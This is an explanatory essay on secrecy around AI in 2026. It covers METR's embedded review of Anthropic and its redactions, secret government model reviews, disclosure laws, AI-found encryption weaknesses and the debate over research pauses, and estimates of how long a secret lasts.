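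In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate but left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was. A rival could not have built anything with that information, so the omission is hard to defend as a safety measure.

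The evidence a company publishes can also be too weak to support its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because newer evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

### Evaluators inside the company

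In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators can read that material and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the reports. However, it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

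In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

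Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later Anthropic declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. Writing for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In the letter, Anthropic did not offer the committee's members even a confidential reading, although the committee is not a rival developer. However, each additional reader does make a leak more likely.

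Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks don't have the power to remove those supervisors.

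METR contradicted Anthropic about the warning threshold, which is evidence that it can act independently. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which may ease the staffing problem, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but evaluators become targets when they hold a company's secrets.

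### Government reviews the public can't see

The US government also tests AI models in secret. Semafor reported that the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks but does not plan to publish the details. It asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The NSA has a key role and wants access to "all" models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part.

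VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. According to the article, the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and, separately, asked companies to pause some research on encryption. VandeHei names no sources for the claim about rejected models and does not identify the models or the legal power officials used. Those models may include the two Anthropic models that officials openly restricted in June.

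Some of this secrecy may be justified, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and attackers could learn from it which weaknesses the government worries about. Semafor's columnist argues that the government is mainly getting a head start on what is coming. He says this could help with cyber offence and defence, and that the government would want to keep it private anyway. He also thinks there is little to hide yet, because the science of testing AI is young. VandeHei approves of the cooperation and considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities.

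Critics reply that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. If the government's tests are poor, outsiders can't find out and suggest better ones. That criticism seems more necessary in a young science like AI testing than in a mature one.

The executive order of June 2026 made cooperation voluntary, so citizens who read it would not expect officials to be rejecting models. If VandeHei is right that this is happening, citizens cannot debate whether officials should reject models, which would fail Thompson's condition for democratic secrecy. The rejected developers know what happened, but a company that expects another review soon has good reason not to complain. The government could publish how many models it has reviewed and delayed, and its legal authority for doing so, without revealing any test questions.

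### Disclosure laws and whistleblowers

AI companies' first promises to tell governments about dangerous models were voluntary, and some were weak. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its existing standard. Google DeepMind said only that it "aims to" share information with the authorities if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk.

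California turned some of these promises into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025. The Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, before they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including some the public has never seen. The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the summaries about internal models through records requests. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

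The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Here too, much of the information goes to regulators who must keep trade secrets confidential. Both laws therefore give officials more information than they give the public.

An employee may be the only person who knows that a company has hidden something even from officials. California's Act bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing serious risks for reporting a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the Act. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The EU's whistleblower rules also protect people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger. Neither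 law lets an employee reveal a classified American assessment of a model.

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of remedy, including whistleblower protection, outside risk assessments and limits on confidentiality. They also include wider legal privileges, which can keep some documents out of court. These privileges could encourage companies to study risks, since a company that expects its opponents to read every internal study has a reason not to commission any. Mandatory experiments, another remedy on the list, would make it harder for a company to avoid learning about risks.

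### How an outsider might judge a company's secrecy

Asking whether a company would keep the same secret if it had no competitors doesn't always reveal its motive. Anthropic's redactions of the METR report are an example. Amodei argues that AI is advancing dangerously fast, so information that speeds up rivals may endanger the public as well as Anthropic's lead. The same redaction would then protect both, and the stated reason doesn't show which mattered more.

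Outsiders can learn more from which facts a company leaves out. If it removes only hazardous or truly sensitive details, some omissions should make it look worse and others better. Comparing one public report with its private version is not enough to establish a pattern, but an evaluator who reads both versions for several years could check whether the omissions mostly favor the company. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, METR (2026) already assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's public reasons.

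A company should also have to give a stronger reason for withholding safety test results than for withholding attack methods. An attacker can use a working jailbreak immediately, but gains much less from learning that a model failed a test or crossed a warning threshold.

Commercial secrets also lose value as rivals catch up, so a company that hides evidence for fear of helping them could set a date for releasing it. Anthropic gave no such date in its letter to the Commons committee, although it said it continues to assess the trade-off.

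## The encryption weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Several AI companies and the US government kept the discovery from the public for months, although it was relevant to almost everyone who uses the internet. Companies also announced two other findings about encryption that year, and many people confused the three.

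| Finding | Made public in 2026 | Kept back | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's quantum algorithm | March | The algorithm, for a few days | Elliptic-curve encryption, once somebody builds a much larger quantum computer |
| Anthropic's lattice papers | 30 November | The papers, during a private review | No system in practice |
| Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately | 2 and 5 December, in outline | The methods, the affected algorithms and the dates of discovery | Some encryption now in use |

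### Google's secret algorithm

Much of the internet relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method with shorter keys than RSA. A user's computer picks a secret number, combines a fixed point on a curve with itself that many times, and publishes the resulting point. This is quick, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover the secret number from the published point in a practical amount of time, though a large enough quantum computer could do so.

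In March 2026 Google announced that this quantum computer could be much smaller than experts had thought. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* (*Scientific American*, 22 September) that Google's algorithm would need 1,175 logical qubits, which are error-corrected units, and more than two million logical operations called Toffoli gates. Experts had previously estimated at least 20 times as many qubits. The record in July was just under 100, so nobody could run the algorithm yet.

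Google's researchers withheld the algorithm because they feared that others would misuse it or quickly improve it. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows something without revealing what they know. Cryptographers invented such proofs in the 1980s and often explain them with a story about a tunnel. The tunnel forks just inside its entrance, and the two passages meet at a locked door. Anna says she knows the code for the door, and Ben wants to be sure that she does.

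1. Anna goes in and takes the left or right passage while Ben waits outside, so he doesn't know which she chose.
2. Ben walks to the fork and calls out the passage he wants her to return by.
3. If she is already in that passage, she just walks back. If she isn't, she has to open the door and come through.
4. They repeat this until Ben is satisfied.

Without the code, Anna could obey Ben only about half the time. Her chance of getting through 20 rounds by luck is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Ben ends up almost certain that she knows the code, but he has learned nothing about it.

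When a proof is published, nobody is there to call out a passage as Ben did, so software usually derives the questions from a hash of what the prover has already committed to. This prevents the prover from choosing easy questions. Google had to prove that it had an algorithm that worked within the stated numbers of qubits and gates, which is more complicated than proving knowledge of a door code.

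The first version of the proof was flawed. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found that anyone could also use it to "prove" false claims, including that an algorithm with no Toffoli gates could break the encryption. Such an algorithm could not perform any logical operations. Google's researchers corrected the proof in mid-April. The flaw did not reveal the algorithm, but for some weeks readers had to take Google's word for a result that the proof was meant to let them verify.

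The algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, and Bischoff concludes that the secrecy backfired. Google may have shortened that time by revealing to other experts that a far more efficient algorithm existed and how many qubits it used. In the meantime, other scientists could not build on the work, and some asked whether companies would regularly publish this way.

### How a guessable hash gives a secret away

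Posting a hash, as Anthropic does in its ledger of software flaws, is a simpler way to vouch for a secret. But anyone can hash a guess at the hidden text and see whether the two hashes match, so the method is safe only if the text is hard to guess.

A research paper's title is a bad choice of text to hash, because other people can guess titles and check each guess against the hash. Suppose some cryptographers post the hash of an unpublished paper's five-word title, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. There are 10¹⁵ possible titles, and a graphics card that tests ten billion a second could try them all in about 28 hours. Someone who knew the cryptographers' field, or asked a language model for likely titles, might need only seconds. A title such as "A faster attack on" a named cipher would then reveal that the attack exists and what it breaks, before the cipher's users had any warning.

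The cryptographers could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before calculating the hash, and publishing the number later with the title. An outsider would then also have to guess the number, which is practically impossible if the number is long enough. But even a well-made commitment reveals that its author has a secret, and people may try to guess it in other ways.

### Anthropic shows its lattice papers to outsiders first

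Anthropic handled its lattice results more conventionally. Lattices are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The main US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers, rely on lattice problems that are hard to solve. One of these standards, ML-KEM, already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic.

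*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately shared its findings with several cryptographers and the US government in November. A newly formed panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, studied them before Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. An internal version of Claude had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the standards. Three of the papers contained results that support the security of lattice systems.

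The panel released its assessment alongside the papers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the panel found the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest settings of the standards, which is more work than any computer could ever do. The panel also found no new way for ordinary computers to break the standards. It expected researchers to improve the attack and considered it an open question whether the attack could ever become practical, so it advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption and to combine methods based on different mathematics.

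This was close to the coordinated disclosure that researchers use for software flaws, and it was easy because the attack was harmless for now. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) had described two earlier attacks. Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and had found a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic seems to publish attacks that threaten nobody yet and withhold those that might. This rule is sensible, but it lets people who learn of an unpublished result guess that its target is in use.

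### From the November rumours to the joint statement

While outside cryptographers were reading the lattice papers, rumours about what was coming spread for about two weeks. Some social media posts falsely claimed that AI had broken RSA.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-November | Rumours start that AI has broken widely used encryption |
| 26 November | *Nature* runs a story about a possible cryptographic breakthrough |
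| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers, and The Information reports that OpenAI has told researchers to avoid code-breaking mathematics |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed weaknesses, and eight technology companies back their advice |
| 3 December | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues its own statement, and the *New York Times* reports that the NSA asked for research pauses |
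| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they separately found weaknesses |

The review panel accidentally made the rumours worse. Before Anthropic published, someone posted a link to the panel's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Knodel noted on 3 December that people took the careful procedure itself as evidence of a catastrophe. Soviet physicists had drawn a similar conclusion, correctly in their case, from a gap in American journals.

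The lattice papers seemed to settle the matter for two days. On 30 November, a US government source called Anthropic's work theoretical, and Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said it would not threaten today's encryption. Constantin (2026) reported both statements that day in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*.

Then on 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US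 Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" the same day.

Officials did not name the companies or the affected algorithms, so at first it was unclear whether they meant the lattice papers. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses had nothing to do with those papers. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies also said that the post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said they had consulted the government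 closely about what to disclose and when.

Anthropic wrote on 30 November, correctly, that its lattice results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. But it had reportedly paused its other cryptography research in October, so it probably already knew about the unpublished weaknesses. Anyone who thought the lattice papers were the worst Anthropic had found remained mistaken until the government's warning. Anthropic didn't lie, but by withholding information it could easily have left readers with the same false belief a lie would have produced.

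### Working out the secret from the warning

*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), written on the day of the government's warning, concluded from the NSA's instructions that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or significantly weaker than people had thought. The agency told operators to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Those include P-256 and Curve25519, two very common 256-bit curves. The NSA still accepted P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as temporary substitutes. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no big advance in building quantum ones.

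There were reasons to doubt this. On the same day, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list ten years earlier, so the curve's absence from the new guidance was weak evidence of a new attack. int08h (2026) summarizes this exchange in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) noted that the NSA had never said the listed methods were weak, and that it did not approve any of them for national security systems anyway.

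On 3 December, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the elliptic curve P-256 was broken. He reminded readers that cryptographers call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical. Cook (2026) reported in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that by 5 December the rumours included a formula. The best published attack on an elliptic-curve key of N bits takes about 2^(N/2) steps, and the rumoured one would take about 2^(N/3).

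| Key length | Steps with the best published attack | Steps with the rumoured attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 2¹²⁸ | about 2⁸⁵ |
| 384 bits | 2¹⁹² | 2¹²⁸ |

For a 256-bit key, that would make the attack trillions of times easier. Cook guessed that the energy alone might still cost about $100 million, and other rough calculations range from $10 million to $1 billion. If so, an attacker would need a government's budget and a very valuable target, which would explain why officials denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. A 384-bit key would be as strong as people had thought a 256-bit key was, which would explain why the NSA still accepts P-384. The rumour fits the public evidence well, but somebody could have invented it to fit that evidence. Neither company has confirmed any of it.

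A foreign intelligence agency could follow the same discussion. Elliptic curves were always an obvious target, so such an agency may have learned less from the NSA's list than from the news that AI models had succeeded where people had apparently failed. An agency that had given up on the problem now has a reason to try a good model on it. If the rumoured formula is correct, the agency also knows how much improvement to expect.

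Officials could have given attackers less information by telling everyone to replace all older encryption at once, without a list, but a bank with thousands of systems would not have known where to start.

### Conflicting advice, faster upgrades and a fall in bitcoin

Experts and officials contradicted one another about how worried people should be. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said on 2 December that the government had briefed his company and that people should assume RSA and elliptic-curve encryption were affected. According to Shostack, Prince first told people not to ignore the news, then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the upgrade a strategic priority, not an emergency. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as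 government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but thought businesses should still upgrade quickly.

NIST, which sets the civilian standards, said the least. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes its short statement of 3 December, which named no algorithms and did not appear on the agency's news pages. In it, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and also told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their upgrades. The reassurance seemed to concern only Anthropic's published research. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak, so the people best able to correct a false rumour cannot do so.

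Despite the confusion, the warning got people to act. An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, but their most important systems had to switch by 2030 for exchanging keys and by 2031 for digital signatures. NIST now plans a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own upgrades forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. On 3 December, Google's Chrome team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that vouch for websites' identities. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also sped up its plans.

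Early action matters even if nobody can break the encryption yet. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A company that upgrades in 2027 protects the messages it sends afterwards, but not any that adversaries have already collected.

The warning also had downsides. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that bitcoin, whose owners authorize payments with elliptic-curve signatures, had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December. Justin Drake, a bitcoin security researcher, told people with less than $10 million that they did not need to do anything and should beware of scams. A rushed upgrade can take down an important system even without an attack, and Soghoian feared that organizations would upgrade without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing how computers stored dates before 2000.

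Officials might have reduced the panic by stating what was safe. On 5 December the companies said that the unpublished weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. Officials could have said this equally plainly three days earlier, and it would have helped an attacker very little. Saying whether RSA is affected would be riskier. The *Financial Times* reported that it is not, but official confirmation would narrow an attacker's search.

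### Research pauses and the NSA's proposed rules

The encryption weaknesses led OpenAI to stop looking for more, which is unusual for the secrets that companies keep about AI. On 30 November The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, its chief research officer, had told staff to stop using AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to int08h, which quotes the article. The restricted subjects included factoring whole numbers, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Engineers also use satisfiability to check chip designs, so a broad pause could delay work unrelated to cryptography.

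On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work done by a small team that coordinates closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

Reuters added to this on 6 December, citing two people familiar with the matter whom it did not name. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carries the report. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The sources also described three rules that the NSA is considering:

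- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work.
- Commercial users of AI would face limits on using it to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking.

The NSA has shown the proposals to AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the government intends them as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' questions. The US government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and Reuters judged that such a rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s. AI companies are already moving towards the second proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they were strengthening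 safeguards against their models helping to develop such attacks.

VandeHei gave a similar account on 6 December but was not sure that every company had paused. He reported that since the summer the three companies had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. That fear is a reason to do less of the research, because results can be stolen even if they are never published.

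### Whether the government should control the research

In a podcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government is right to decide who sees the results and when. He presented encryption as a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. OpenAI benefits from good relations with the officials who review its models, so Altman's support is less telling than an independent cryptographer's would be.

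Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had published a different view two days earlier, before Reuters reported the proposals. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies but opposes slowing the research itself. It argues that people trust encryption only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that a few American laboratories cannot keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. Goldwasser has a business interest as a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

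In their joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser to explain why they test what their models can do to encryption. According to Reuters, both had already paused such research at the NSA's request. They may have meant to defend the tests they had already run, but the statement did not mention the pauses.

Other critics objected to the proposals directly. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed to attack. Castro wrote it on 7 December for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Its main historical example is the Clipper chip, a 1993 government plan for encryption with keys held by officials. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government later abandoned the plan. Under a clearance rule,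 an outsider like Blaze might not be allowed to use the best tools for finding such a flaw. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), also from 7 December, reported that large companies and independent experts thought the controls would harm national security. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

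Altman and Goldwasser both accept that someone should control when a dangerous result comes out, but they disagree about whether to keep searching. A pause may keep some results from thieves, and it may delay a discovery for as long as American models stay ahead. But it also stops researchers from testing the lattice-based encryption that governments and companies are hurrying to switch to, since lattice problems were on Chen's list of subjects to avoid. If a practical attack on lattices exists, it would be much better to find it in 2027 than after everyone has switched.

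The first-look proposal raises another problem, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. If the agency sees a weakness first, it can exploit it, as it did for five years with the Windows flaw behind WannaCry. The government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws might at least force a debate, but Soghoian thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

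Some people suspect that the NSA has already kept such a secret. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) points out that the agency stopped approving P-256 in 2015 while still approving larger curves. Wang theorizes that the NSA knew of an expensive attack, and warned the public in 2026 only because AI models had shown that others could find it too. There is no direct evidence for this, and the agency could have preferred larger keys out of caution. But if the NSA sees future findings first, the public will not be able to tell whether it is withholding one unless someone outside the agency takes part in deciding what to disclose.

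### How long the secret can last

Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other. Outsiders took between four and about 16 years to rediscover three secrets that government and industry cryptographers kept in the 1970s, so the new weaknesses look much harder to keep secret. However, the two companies have very similar tools, and both were deliberately testing their models on cryptography. Their discoveries show that the best unreleased models can find these weaknesses, but they are weaker evidence of what a mathematician working alone or a company with an older model could find.

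Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. The overlap matters because it can be used to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose each company found four weaknesses. If three were the same, there are probably only five or six that such models can find (4 × 4 ÷ 3). If only one was the same, there are about 16, and most are still undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if similar models tend to notice the same weaknesses. The companies could disclose the overlap without giving away a method, and people deciding how fast to replace their encryption would learn how many more weaknesses to expect.

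The next discoverer will probably need a model as good as the ones that made the first discoveries. OpenAI seems to have matched Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability within eight months, and the companies warned on 5 December that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. A third laboratory could plausibly find the weaknesses during 2027, and a thief could get them sooner. Using them may still take a great deal of computing power, at least until somebody improves the attack.

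If the secret lasts a year, Anthropic and OpenAI should have time to finish upgrading their own systems. But the secrecy would end at least two years before the first deadline in the June executive order, so it matters how far officials now bring those deadlines forward.

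## When secrecy worked, when it failed and what it cost

IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis from outsiders for about 16 years, but a third laboratory may find the encryption weaknesses of 2026 within a year or so. A secret can last for years without protecting anyone, so how long it lasts is a poor guide to its value. The table compares one well-documented secret from each of nine cases.

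| What people withheld | Who decided | How long, and how it ended | Harm it plausibly prevented | Cost to defenders and science | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, from 1940 | A committee of American physicists | About five years, until after the war | Perhaps some months of German progress on graphite | British physicists also lacked the graphite figure, and the silence alerted a Soviet physicist | None |
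| Ordinary US official secrets | Officials with delegated authority | Often 25 years or more, until a set date, a review or a leak | Real for military plans and informants, but unmeasured | Courts, citizens and other agencies lacked evidence they needed | An oversight office and an appeals panel, both inside the government |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | IBM, after talks with the NSA | About 16 years, until outsiders rediscovered it | Loss of access to some foreign codes | Designers of other ciphers left them weak | None |
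| The Windows flaw behind WannaCry | The NSA | About five years, until a theft | Unknown, since the intelligence it yielded is secret | Billions of dollars in damage | An interagency process, apparently not used until after the theft |
| A botulinum toxin gene, 2013 | Its discoverer and a journal | 14 months, until tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked | Probably none | Government laboratories waited more than two years for the strain | The journal's reviewers |
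| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Nine weeks until a model with safeguards went on sale; versions without them are still restricted | Possibly some attacks on unpatched software | Most small organizations had no early access | Governments and invited testers checked the later safeguards |
| Dangerous answers from AI models | Each developer | Continuing, though a jailbreak or another model may supply the answer | Unclear, and probably greater for planning than for laboratory work | Biologists and security researchers lost legitimate help | Anyone can test a public model's refusals |
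| Evidence behind METR's 2026 report | Anthropic | Continuing, with no release date | Possibly faster progress by rivals | Outsiders cannot verify METR's findings | METR read the evidence |
| The encryption weaknesses of 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, with US officials | Some months so far; the methods are still secret | Possibly codebreaking by foreign states | Confused advice and paused research | None known outside the government |

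In every case except the fission papers, the people who held the secret, or officials working with them, decided whether to keep it. Choosing one secret per case also leaves out two secrets that went better. Technology companies kept the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws private for seven months while they prepared repairs, and Microsoft's researchers did much the same for two years with the gap in DNA screening.

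### Whom a secret keeps the knowledge from

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to explain why the results of secrecy differ so much. They wrote after the argument over GPT-2, in which OpenAI and its critics both borrowed ideas from software security. In their framework, the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders could turn it into a fix.

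Attackers may discover withheld knowledge themselves or learn it from one another. Researchers often add that somebody else will soon publish it, as Joliot's group did in 1939. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept this as a reason to publish, and think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to set a field's norms, but it doesn't help a bank decide how quickly to replace a cipher. The bank needs to know when the next laboratory is likely to find the attack, whether or not that laboratory follows the norms.

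Publication most helps attackers who have the skill to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Aum Shinrikyo's biologists were probably below it, since a better recipe would not have given them the practical skill they lacked. Soviet physicists were above it for much of what they stole, which is why estimates of the time this saved them are modest.

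Which people secrecy stops also depends on what gets out. EternalBlue was a finished exploit, so its leak helped many people who could not have written one from a description of the flaw. With GPT-2, two master's students were able to build a copy from the published paper, so withholding the weights mainly stopped people who couldn't raise about $50,000.

Whether defenders can use the knowledge varies even more. Software makers can often write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet, so Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare. Nuclear engineering is at the other extreme, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear attack. Door locks fall somewhere between. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's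 master key from the key to a single door. Building owners could fully fix the problem only by replacing the lock system.

The encryption weaknesses resemble the lock problem. The remedy, post-quantum encryption, already exists, but somebody has to install it in every affected system.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expected AI research to be riskier to publish than software flaws, because AI can exploit ordinary human habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognizing one another by voice. But much of what AI companies held back in 2026 concerned software and ciphers, which people can repair or replace, though slowly. For those findings, the older lessons from software security are more useful than Shevlane and Dafoe expected.

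They considered only security and deliberately left out benefits such as scientific progress and public control over research. Their framework therefore can't settle most disputes about overclassification. In the *Reynolds* case, for example, the accident report wouldn't have helped an attacker or a defender much, but the widows needed it for their lawsuit.

### How long a secret is likely to last

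If others have the same chance r of rediscovering a secret each year, the chance that it stays secret for t years is (1 − r)^t. At RAND's rate for software flaws, 5.7% a year, a secret has about an 84% chance of lasting three years (0.943³). At 20% a year, the chance falls to about 51% (0.8³).

The higher rate comes from the top of the range Herr and colleagues first estimated. Their revised version puts the overall figure at 12.7%, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones. If 12.7% is treated as a yearly rate, a secret has a 67% chance of lasting three years.

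Real rediscovery rates vary. At a constant 5.7% a year, outsiders should have found 56% of RAND's flaws after 14 years, but CyberScoop reports that they had found only 40%. They probably found the easy ones early, and the rest were harder than average. Suppose that half of an agency's secrets are easy, with a 50% chance of rediscovery each year, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. About 49% would stay secret for three years, roughly the same as if every secret had a 20% chance. But 30% would stay secret for ten years, compared with 11% at a uniform 20%.

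The formula also leaves out theft, which ended the secrecy of the Windows flaw. Adding a 10% yearly chance of theft to RAND's rate lowers the chance that a flaw stays secret for three years from 84% to 61%.

### When several laboratories run similar models

If five laboratories search independently, and each has a 20% chance of finding the secret in a year, the chance that it stays secret for three years is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. But AI laboratories train similar models on much the same public text, so their searches are not independent. If one model has found a flaw, a similar model is more likely to find it too, which raises each laboratory's yearly chance. Similar models also miss the same flaws, so a fifth laboratory adds less risk than it would if the searches were independent.

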